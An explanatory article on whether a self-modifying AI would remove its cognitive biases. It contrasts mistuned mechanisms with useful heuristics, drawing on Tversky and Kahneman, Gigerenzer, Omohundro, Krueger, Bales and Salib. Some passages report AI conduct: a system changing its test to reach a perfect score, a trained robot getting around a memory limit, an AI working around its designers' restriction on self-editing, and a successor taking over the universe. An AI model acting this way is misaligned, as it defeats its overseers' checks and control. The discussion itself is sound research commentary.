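# Would a self-modifying AI remove its cognitive biases? Correcting a mistuned system and discarding a useful heuristic

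## What are a bias, a heuristic and a self-modification?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correctness. For example, someone who nearly always guesses strangers' ages too high has a bias, while someone who guesses too high about as often as too low is merely inaccurate. A self-modifying AI is a system that can change its own workings, for instance by editing the instructions it runs on or by retraining itself. Such an AI may remove some of its biases but not others. Some biases are simply the result of poor tuning. Others come from useful shortcuts, or heuristics, and a system that deleted one of these would lose its benefits along with the bias.

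### A bias needs a standard

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number they have just seen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

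Tversky and Kahneman explained that people start from a number, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. The starting number may be given to them or come from their own partial calculation. In one experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product equal to 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw it written in the opposite order.

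Anchoring counts as a bias by either of two possible standards. One is consistency. The students should have given the same answer whichever end the multiplication started from, but the two groups' estimates differed. The other is measured accuracy, and both groups' estimates were far too low.

But five seconds is not long, and a person with other things to do might reasonably stop early. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) varied the penalties for error and time. Their participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable and ten past departures. Before each prediction, they answered whether he would depart before or after a certain time, which was sometimes early and sometimes late and served as an anchor. Every prediction started with 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 10 points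 per unit of error, in some they lost 30 points per second, and in others both penalties or neither applied.

As usual, the anchors biased people's predictions, which averaged 12.06 minutes of delay after a late anchor and 10.03 after an early one. But participants adjusted further from the anchor when errors were penalized and time was not, covering 44.4% of the distance to the true value. They covered only 24.5% when time was penalized and errors were not.

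That is the direction one would expect from a person who stops adjusting when further effort no longer pays. In a companion paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, the same group applied a mathematical theory of limited rationality to numerical estimation. In their model a person picks the number of adjustments, n, that makes this sum as small as possible:

total cost = (price of error × expected error after n adjustments) + (price of time × time that n adjustments take)

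If there is any penalty for taking time, the best n will usually leave some error, which biases the estimate towards the anchor. Behaviour that minimises such a sum is usually called resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited computation when the penalty for computing is included. Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchoring "might not be a cognitive bias after all".

The "might" is justified because the experiment shows only that people adjust more when errors are penalized more, not that they stop at the best point. It used only two levels of each penalty, one for errors and one for time, so people may simply have switched between a quick mode and a careful one, as the paper acknowledges. After exclusions, it had only 43 participants. A penalty for time also explains why someone would stop adjusting early, but not why they would start from an arbitrary number. The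 paper suggests that people may take a number in a question as a hint. That is plausible for a question about a bus, but less so when the number comes from a wheel spun in front of them.

Still, the example shows that the same estimate can be biased when judged on accuracy alone and close to ideal when judged on both accuracy and time. A claim that a judgement is biased is therefore incomplete without a stated standard.

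### Other things people call bias

Statisticians use the word more narrowly. The bias of an estimator, meaning a method for calculating an unknown quantity from data, is its average error over many samples:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E[ ] stands for the average. A scale that reads two kilograms heavy has a bias of +2 kg. The definition does not make a biased method a bad one, since a method with zero average error can still miss widely in both directions. This is the sense in which Lieder and colleagues accept that their participants were biased while doubting that they reasoned badly.

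In public debate about AI, "bias" more often means unfair treatment of a group of people. This moral sense is distinct from the statistical one, but *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* (Stinson, 2022) sets out how statistical bias can result in morally important bias. For example, if a bank fits a loan model mostly to applicants from one region, the model may make large average errors about everyone else, and those errors affect who gets a loan.

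Danks and London (2017) complain that arguments about algorithms have suffered because some people use the word "bias" to describe and others use it to condemn. Their paper, *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, returns to an older, neutral meaning, in which a bias is any deviation from a standard, and sorts biases by the kind of standard involved. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, accepts both uses, since calling a referee biased is a criticism but calling a coin biased is only a description. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the neutral sense at all. The disagreement is relevant to self-modifying AI because, if calling something a bias always criticises it, "useful bias" is close to a contradiction and removing every bias is right by definition. Naming the standard avoids most of this problem, because one can then say that an estimate departs from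 accuracy without saying whether anyone should correct it.

### Heuristics, and two ways of studying them

A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores some information or skips some computation. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe one that sorts incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. One question is whether the patient is over 62.5 years old, and how far over makes no difference. The procedure can end after the first answer, and it never weighs one answer against another.

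A heuristic is a procedure, whereas a bias is a pattern in the judgements a procedure produces. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the perception of distance. People judge an object to be nearer when they see it more sharply. The rule has some validity, because in any scene the more distant objects look less sharp. But it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The same rule produces both the good judgements and the bad ones, so a person who stopped using sharpness would lose both. Allowing for the weather would reduce the error while keeping the rule.

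The research tradition that Tversky and Kahneman began looks mainly at errors. A typical experiment poses a problem whose right answer is known from probability theory or a factual record, and shows that people err in a predictable direction. In one, subjects read a description of a man called Dick that contained nothing relevant to his profession, and judged the probability that he was an engineer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The right answers were 0.7 and 0.3, but subjects in both conditions said 0.5. People who got no description used the proportions correctly. Other studies tested calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, about 30% of the true values fell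 outside. Researchers with training in statistics made similar mistakes when they relied on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman argued that experience does not correct poor calibration because a person would have to group past predictions by confidence and tally how often each group was right, which hardly anyone does naturally. They still described heuristics as "quite useful" in general.

The other tradition, led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, studies where heuristics succeed. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out that the word comes from the Greek for "serving to find out or discover", and that for decades it named a respectable way to make computers smart. Chess, for example, has an optimal solution that no machine can compute, so a chess program has to use shortcuts. On their account, experiments in the 1970s turned "heuristic" into a label for what is wrong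 with human thinking. Their favourite counterexample is the outfielder in baseball. Once the ball is high in the air, the player can fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player then reaches the place where the ball lands without calculating wind, spin or speed. The usual defence of such rules is that they give up a little accuracy to save a lot of effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton go further and claim that in some environments a rule that ignores information is more accurate than one that uses it, even when getting and processing the information take no effort.

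The two camps disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Gigerenzer and Brighton do not claim that ignoring more information always helps, nor do Tversky and Kahneman claim that heuristics usually fail. They studied different problems and often judged the answers by different standards.

### How an AI system can change itself

Most current AI systems that might modify themselves are built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well. They then adjust the same weights further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

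A model that carries out tasks also needs a program around it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this program the scaffold: the standing instructions, the memory, the tools the model can use and the logic that decides what happens next. Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own weights, code, instructions, memory or successor. From weakest to strongest, the forms are these:

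1. Editing its own instructions or memory. The system rewrites the text that tells it how to work, or the notes it keeps from earlier tasks. The weights stay as they were, so any tendency that training put there is still present, and the edit can at most work around it.
2. Rewriting the program around the model. The system changes its tools, the order of its steps, or the conditions under which it checks a result before going on.
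3. Retraining its weights. The system produces or selects training examples, something grades them, and a training run alters the model itself.
4. Designing a successor. The system decides how to build a new model, including its structure, its data and its training.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower but more stable. A system that deletes a line from its instructions by mistake can put it back, but if it trains a habit out of its weights, it needs a saved copy of the old weights or another round of training to recover it.

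In 2026 the first three forms exist. Ren and colleagues report that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Retraining without people in the loop is less complete. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) find that most existing work automates one stage at a time, such as generating data or refining answers. They present as a vision for the future the full cycle, in which a model gathers its data, trains on it, tests the result and begins again. Their definition of self-improvement requires the loop to run without continuing human correction but allows other models to serve as teachers or graders.

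Successor design exists only in part, with language models already doing some of the work that goes into later models. Yang and colleagues cite a project in which one model rated web pages for educational value, and developers used the ratings to build a filter for training data. A system that designs and builds its whole successor without human involvement remains hypothetical. As early as the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design better machines. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is also hypothetical, at least in its ideal form. It is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected success.

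Both surveys use the term "self-improvement", but a modification is an improvement only if the result is better by some standard, and something has to judge whether it is. The evaluator is the test, model or person that determines whether a change is kept. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around the start of the 1980s, shows why the evaluator matters. It stored its heuristics as code that it could alter and test, which makes it an unusually direct precursor of self-modifying AI. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed the unproductive heuristics by hand.

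### A scale and a habit

The forum post *Why will an AGI be rational?* argues that an artificial general intelligence, a system with a very general ability to solve problems, would probably rewrite itself to remove its biases. A commenter objected that biases are "multiple things". The commenter wrote that if a bias comes from mistuning, something needs to be corrected rather than thrown away, and that if it is a heuristic, it may be useful, for example when information is limited. The post's author agreed that "correct" was the better word and gave laziness, which saved energy when food was scarce, as an example of a heuristic that may no longer be useful.

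A mechanism is mistuned when another setting of the same mechanism would serve the same goal better, in the same environment and with the same resources. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy is mistuned, and its owner loses nothing by resetting it.

Suppose an AI system does every important calculation twice. The second pass takes time and finds nothing in an ordinary month, so anyone looking for waste in that month's records would put it near the top of the list. Then one day the first calculation is wrong, and catching the error is worth more than all the time spent on checking. The double-checking is a useful heuristic, meaning that removing it would make results worse under present conditions, even after counting the computation it uses. The scale should be reset and the double-checking kept, so a system that can change either one needs a way to tell which it has found.

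## Why expect a self-modifying AI to remove its biases?

A system that could reset the scale or drop the double-checking might do neither. The best-known argument that it would at least look for such changes comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, and that their behaviour will come to approximate that of a rational economic agent unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency.

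### From a goal to rationality

The argument applies to any system that has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot.

The robot can change its own software. Most actions help only once, but a faster search algorithm improves every later game, so self-improvement is worth a good deal of effort. A bad change would also affect every later game. The worst would be a change to the goal, because a robot that stopped caring about chess would have no reason to go back to it. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself in detail before it changes anything, and to state its goal explicitly so that later versions know what to pursue. People already try to improve themselves with therapy, hypnosis and drugs, as Omohundro notes, but they cannot yet understand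 their own mental code, let alone rewrite it.

To predict which changes the system would make, he turns to a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. Utility is a number for how desirable an agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

EU(action) = sum over all possible states of [probability of the state × utility of the action's outcome in that state]

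As Omohundro states the theorem, an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising this sum, using probabilities that it updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. An exploited agent loses resources and gets nothing it values in return.

His simplest case is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person flies to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Each flight takes them to a city they prefer to the one they left, but if every flight costs $100, they end up where they started with $300 less. An airline that knew their preferences could keep selling them the same flights until they ran out of money.

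Rivals in business and in nature exploit weaknesses like this one, which puts pressure on firms and species to lose them. But rivals can only exploit the weaknesses they have found. An AI that examines its own structure can look for vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, and Omohundro thinks it will have an incentive to eliminate all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition leaves room for useful heuristics. A shortcut that saves computation departs from perfect expected utility maximisation, but replacing it would use up the computation it saves, so on Omohundro's terms an AI might keep it.

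Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also suggests that a mind running on a computer could overcome most or all human biases. He treats some of these biases as assumptions or heuristics that no longer suit a modern environment, and others as the best a brain can do with its limited computing power. A digital mind could rewrite its algorithms to fit its environment, or to use the extra computation that better hardware provides.

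For example, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. That often works, but it misses any reasons the growth might stop, which people can consider if they make the effort. Sotala suggests that a digital mind might edit the heuristic so that it no longer accepted the quick answer without further evaluation. This would keep the shortcut but add a check, much as someone who judges distance by how sharp an object looks can allow for haze.

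Sotala argues that limited computation causes some biases, citing evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. This evidence is suggestive at best, since intelligence correlates with education and many other things. Sotala also says that whether an AI could remove its biases depends on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow and difficult.

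### Rational agents as fixed points

*Why will an AGI be rational?* presents a more mathematical version of the argument. It considers a sequence of agents, each produced when the previous one modified itself, and predicts that the sequence will eventually reach a fixed point, meaning an agent that would make no further changes to itself.

If you enter any positive number into a calculator and keep pressing the square root key, the result approaches 1. Starting from 100, the display shows 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and keeps falling until it reaches 1, where it stays because the square root of 1 is 1. Starting from 0.5, it rises to 1. The post argues that self-modifying agents move towards rationality in a similar way. They regard their own irrationalities as flaws and fix them, which for an AI may only require rewriting some code. On this view, rationality is stable under self-modification,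 meaning that an agent able to change it would choose to keep it, while most biases are not stable.

Zero is also a fixed point of the square root, but no other starting number leads there. Similarly, according to the post, some irrational agents might never change. A highly intelligent being might have a strong irrational inclination to leave all its irrationalities alone. But such cases seem artificial and much less numerous than the rational ones, the post argues, so most self-modifying systems would end up rational unless someone designed them otherwise.

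But people design the first version of an AI system rather than drawing it at random from all possible minds, so the number of fixed points of each kind is a poor guide to where any particular system will end up.

Omohundro offers a better reply by considering a system whose designers have given it a revulsion to changing its own source code. He expects the system to treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do the modified computation, or by adding a new layer on top of its code and making the changes there. His argument works if the system dislikes only the act of editing and still wants things that its present code prevents. A system that wanted its habits to continue, in itself and in anything it built, would have no reason to look for a workaround.

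The discussion under the post also narrows the claim. A commenter argued that an AI would correct a mistuned bias rather than discard it, and the author agreed, which left few biases to discard. The commenter doubted that the average human bias should be discarded, but thought some might be, given how far conditions have changed since our ancestors' time. The commenter was less sure about an AI's biases. The author still hoped to be rid of laziness one day, but only while taking care to protect whatever a mind needs for self-preservation and self-healing.

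### An agent that fixes its discounting

The post's example of a flaw that an agent would fix is hyperbolic discounting. An agent discounts when it values a reward less the longer it has to wait, and a simple hyperbolic rule is:

value = amount / (1 + days until the reward arrives)

Suppose an agent with this rule can have either 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12.

| When it compares them | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | Preference |
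|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 | Wait for the 15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | None |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | Take the 10 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait, but on day 10 it takes the 10. It switches only because the first reward is now closer. The rewards haven't changed, and it has learned nothing new about them.

The agent can predict this on day 0. By its day-0 values, it will lose 1.15 − 0.91 = 0.24 by changing its mind later, so it gains from binding its later self if doing so costs less than 0.24 now. A person might do this by asking a friend to hold the money until day 12, and a self-modifying AI could do it by rewriting its discounting rule.

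One might expect it to make itself patient, or to adopt the rule that economists usually treat as rational, in which each extra day of waiting cuts the value by the same percentage. But the day-0 agent is the one choosing, and it will judge any new rule by its own present values. The rule that does best on that test keeps the day-0 weights and ties them to the calendar:

value = amount / (1 + date on which the reward arrives, counting from day 0)

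When day 10 comes, the two rewards are still worth 0.91 and 1.15, so the agent waits as planned. The repair has removed the inconsistency but left the original impatience. If the agent can choose between 10 on day 0 and 100 on day 10, it takes the 10, as it would have before the repair, because 100/11 is only 9.09.

According to the post, such an agent will become more long-term minded over time, and in a sense this one does. On day 100, it gives that day a weight of 1/101 and day 102 a weight of 1/103, so it will wait two days for a gain of 2%. The unmodified agent would wait only if the amount tripled. But the repaired agent hasn't become more patient, since it is still following its preferences from day 0, which give the two days almost equal weight. If it had rewritten its rule on day 10, it would have fixed that day's weights and taken the 10.

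In a comment on Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), Donald Hobson describes a more unusual agent with the same problem. It cares only about the next hour, so it builds a successor that cares only about the first hour after the successor's creation. Aeons later, the successor has taken over the universe and is spending all its resources on time travel and on the possibility that its clock is wrong. Krueger replied that a completely short-sighted agent, which looks no further than its current decision, probably would not build a successor.

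### Consistent and still wrong

The discounting agent can find its flaw by comparing its plans with one another, without checking anything in the outside world. Many other errors do not show up in such a comparison.

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy shows 12 kg for a 10 kg dog and 7 kg for a 5 kg cat, which makes 19 kg, but it shows 17 kg when both animals stand on it. The owner can tell from the readings alone that the scale is wrong. If the scale instead reads 10% heavy, it shows 11 kg for the dog, 5.5 kg for the cat and 16.5 kg for the two together. These readings are consistent, so the owner will go on trusting the scale until they weigh something whose weight they already know.

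Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. An agent that gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads and a 30% chance of tails has consistent probabilities, so nobody can offer it a set of bets that is sure to take its money. It will still lose on average to anyone who knows that the coin is fair. The flips provide evidence against its belief, but the agent can correct itself only if it records the results and is willing to learn from them.

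The threat of exploitation pushes an agent to be consistent, which may or may not make it more accurate. In Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment, people's estimates of a product depended on the order of the numbers. An agent that noticed this discrepancy in its own estimates could remove it by always starting with the smallest number, but its estimates would still be far too low. One commenter on *Why will an AGI be rational?* worried about confusing rationality in the economist's sense, which concerns getting what one wants, with the kind that concerns forming beliefs well.

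Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so a capable AI has a reason to look for evidence against its own beliefs. But it cannot find all of that evidence by reading its code, because a wrong belief that is consistent with its other beliefs will look correct when the AI examines itself.

### Does capability bring rationality with it?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, calls the general idea the convergent rationality thesis and suspects it is wrong. He thinks Omohundro assumes an AI already rational enough to want to improve itself, and that many AI systems may never become that rational.

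Krueger's example is a program that learns to sort data into categories. Some cases are ambiguous, so better predictions alone will not get it to 100% accuracy. It would get there if the test contained only one category, so a system whose goal really was a perfect score would try to change the test. Yet in his experience, ordinary learning algorithms do not seem to try this even when they can, and they become more accurate without becoming more like agents.

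He compares the possible limit to counting. If you start with a finite number and keep adding 1, you never reach infinity. Self-improvement might likewise make an imperfect agent somewhat more rational each time without ever taking it past a certain level. The only agents above that level would be those that started above it.

Krueger calls his treatment hand-wavy and offers considerations on both sides. Rationality looks like a design choice, since developers can make an agent short-sighted or build a false model of the world into it. But built-in limits can fail. A commenter cites a simulated robot that OpenAI trained without internal memory. OpenAI believed that in some cases the robot stored information in the position of its arms. If so, it got around the limit through ordinary training, without modifying itself.

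Other commenters thought that the question of drift hardly matters, because people want things done and will deliberately build AI systems that pursue goals. Krueger agrees that this is the larger source of risk but considers it a separate argument. If the commenters are right, developers may remove many of the biases themselves, and they will start with those that hurt the results they measure.

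### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales questions Omohundro's step from exploitation to rationality. His first objection is that the theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences, but arguments like the one about Memphis exist for only three. An agent violates the fourth, continuity, if it would pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome no matter how small the probability. Paying to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk may be odd, but the agent gets something it values for its penny, so this is not exploitation in Omohundro's sense.

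Most of Bales's case concerns whether immunity to exploitation is worth having. A weakness that nobody uses costs nothing, and anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI has other methods, such as feeding it false information. He gives company boards as an example of exploitable decision-makers that do well anyway. Suppose that three directors rank three plans, from best to worst, as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
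- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

A majority of the directors prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The board therefore has the same circular preference as the traveller, although each director's preferences are consistent. Many boards still vote by majority in competitive markets, presumably because circular preferences seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

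Immunity to biases also takes effort that an AI might put to better use elsewhere, for instance in learning about finance. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so an AI could at best approximate it.

An agent with circular preferences faces a further problem in repairing them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To break the circle, it has to build a successor that lacks one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will give up resources to exchange C for A, which the present agent considers a change for the worse. Dropping a different preference creates the same problem with another pair of options. Repair was easier for the discounting agent, because one repair was best by its day-0 values. An agent with circular preferences might still accept a successor that it partly disagrees with, if going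 round the circle was wasting enough of its resources.

Someone has to recognise circular preferences before the AI can correct them. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This behaviour is a sign of a flaw if the agent's preferences are circular, but not if it simply likes different foods at different times.

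*AI prediction case study 5*, which presents part of a paper by Sotala and two colleagues, adds that an agent can be open to exploitation in theory and still lose little in practice. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they do not generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would not tolerate even small avoidable losses, but an agent still deciding whether to become one might. It may also worry about losing things it values, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything that its utility function leaves out.

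Bales concludes, more modestly, that the work of making AI systems competent will probably also make them less exploitable than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. He is unsure whether to expect self-modification to contribute. His prediction is more believable than the claim that an AI would remove every irrationality, and it fits Omohundro's own condition about expense. An AI of this kind would fix the flaws that harm it and leave many others alone.

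### Would it risk changing itself at all?

Omohundro thought that a system's concern for its goals would make it careful about modifying itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this concern would often make it refuse, because an improved version might pursue different goals and would be better at pursuing them. The original, he argues, has much the same reason to fear the improved version as humans have to fear a superhuman AI.

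Salib argues that training the new version on the same objective, the formula that scores a system during training, is not a reliable precaution, because systems often learn to pursue something that merely accompanied a high score. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

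The same could happen between an AI and its successor. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into shape. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor earns more reward, but the original, which cares about bending, would regard the successor as a disaster.

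An AI could avoid this danger if it knew how to give a successor its own goals, which is a version of the alignment problem that developers face. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than aligning one. If so, the first systems able to improve themselves would probably see the risk and wait until they had solved alignment. He accepts that a system unable to see the risk would improve itself anyway, and that competition might push even cautious systems to do the same, though he expects AIs to be better than humans at agreeing to stop. Language models already help to build later models, but developers assign them that work, so it is weak evidence of what they would choose.

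Salib's argument applies best to retraining and to building successors. Editing standing instructions is less risky because an AI can easily undo the edits. It could also test a change on copies of itself first, as Sotala suggests, although some harmful effects might take a long time to appear. An AI that took Salib's warning seriously might therefore correct small faults in its instructions but refuse to retrain, leaving the biases in its weights.

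## When does a biased method give better decisions?

An AI that left some biases in its weights would not always be worse off. A biased method can give better decisions when data are scarce, when one kind of mistake does far more harm than another, or when a better answer takes more computation than it is worth. With scarce data, the biased method can be more accurate. In the other two cases it usually makes more or larger errors, but these do less harm than the mistakes it prevents or matter less than the computation it saves.

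### Two tomato plants

A gardener wants to know how much a fertiliser adds to the height of her tomato plants. The true average gain is 1 cm, but the gain on a single plant has a variance of 4, so it typically differs from the average by about 2 cm. She has tried the fertiliser on only two plants.

The obvious estimate is the average of her two measurements. It has no bias, because if she repeated the trial many times, her estimates would average 1 cm. But she has only one pair of plants, and they may be unusual. Suppose she therefore halves the average, reasoning that most fertilisers do little. Over many trials this estimate would average 0.5 cm, so it has a bias of −0.5 cm.

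Statisticians compare such methods by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part of the quantity being estimated, and no method can reduce it. The noise is zero if the gardener only wants to know the true average gain.

Averaging two plants cuts the variance from 4 to 2, and halving that average divides the variance by four, to 0.5. The table compares these two estimates with two others.

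| Estimate | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the average | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A third of the average | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Always zero | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The unbiased estimate is the worst of the four. The gardener would do better to ignore her plants and guess zero. If she wanted to predict the gain of her next plant, noise would add 4 to every error, but their ranking would stay the same.

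With two plants and this much variation, halving the average gives a smaller error as long as the true gain is less than about 2.4 cm. If the fertiliser added 3 cm, half the average would have a bias of −1.5 and an error of 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.75, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Dividing by three is best for a gain of exactly 1 cm, but she would have to know the gain already to work that out.

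The same thing happens when people fit curves. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a yearly temperature pattern, a polynomial of degree 3, and fitted curves of various degrees to samples of 30 noisy observations. The degree-2 curve predicted better on average than the degree-10 curve, even though it is always biased because it has too few bends to match the true pattern. The degree-10 curve can match the pattern exactly, but it also bent to follow the noise. Fitting a sample so closely that predictions suffer is called overfitting. For real temperatures in London in 2000, a degree-12 curve fitted the samples more closely than simpler curves, but a degree-4 curve predicted best.

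### Take-the-best against regression

Some of the best-known evidence for simple rules comes from a heuristic called take-the-best. It guesses which of two things scores higher on some measure, using yes/no facts known as cues. It ranks the cues by validity:

validity = correct guesses / (correct guesses + wrong guesses)

Take-the-best ranks each cue using only the pairs of options on which the cue differs. To choose between two options, it goes down the ranking until it reaches a cue that is true of one and not the other, chooses the option that the cue points to, and ignores the remaining cues.

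Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, use the take-the-best rule to guess which of two American cities has more homelessness. The rule checks cues from most to least valid and decides on the first one that differs between the cities. The most valid cue is rent control, at 0.90. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has it, so the rule moves on to the next cue, a low vacancy rate, and correctly picks Chicago. Between Chicago and New York, the rule wrongly picks New York because it has rent control. Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New York had 5,024. A cue about public housing further down the list would have favoured Chicago, but the rule stops at rent control.

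The natural alternative is multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight. It chooses the weights that fit past data most closely and allows for overlapping information among the cues. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each problem had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. Each method learned from half the objects and made predictions about the other half.

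Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better on average. It also used fewer cues, 2.4 per decision compared with 7.7 for regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences at talks to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

A third method, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight. It also beat regression. Earlier comparisons had unfairly favoured tallying, because researchers tested only regression on new data. The 1999 contest tested both methods on new data.

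Martignon and Laskey also tried a Bayesian network on the same 20 problems. It estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days of computing time. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the network was more accurate than take-the-best, but by no more than three percentage points on average. That is an impressive result for a rule one can apply by hand, but the network is the better choice when the extra accuracy matters and there are a few days to compute it.

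### Where the rule works

Sometimes take-the-best loses nothing by stopping early. Suppose the best weights for the cues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the later cues can never overturn the first cue that differs between the options, and adding up all the weighted cues would give the same answer. Four of the 20 problems had this structure.

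In other cases take-the-best gains by ignoring information. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a more careful version, which re-estimates each cue's validity after allowing for the cues already consulted. That uses more of the information in the data, but each new estimate can go wrong. In tests in two artificial environments, take-the-best did better where every cue was as closely correlated with the answer as possible, and the careful version did better where the cues were uncorrelated with one another.

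Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, and almost all the difference in performance came from variance. So a rule can ignore information without being statistically biased. It may perform better simply because it changes less from one sample to the next, and it may perform worse even when its bias is zero.

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to divide money optimally among investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of equal division with 14 more sophisticated models on seven investment problems. The models estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data. Equal division uses no data, yet it ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of performance, second on another and fifth on a third. None of the models consistently earned more than equal division.

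People seem to adjust their rules to the problem when they get feedback. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. One group's feedback agreed with take-the-best about 90% of the time, and their choices came to match take-the-best more often. Another group's feedback mostly agreed with a weighted sum of all the cues, and their choices came to match take-the-best less often.

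### Is ignoring information ever best?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that this is because the rules ignore information. They argue that regression goes wrong because it relies too heavily on the data, and that a better method would combine all the data with a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing the data.

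Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

squared error on the training data + θ × sum of the squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ penalises large weights, which amounts to a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. As θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero, and if one knows in advance which way each cue points, they also become equal relative to one another. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two options, so the method ends up counting cues equally, which is tallying. Parpart and her co-authors derive take-the-best in a similar way, from an infinitely strong prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues.

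Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on the 20 problems from the 1999 contest, using 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons where the data allowed. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20 problems. They conclude that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal". In the gardener's table, likewise, guessing a third of the average beats guessing either the average itself or zero.

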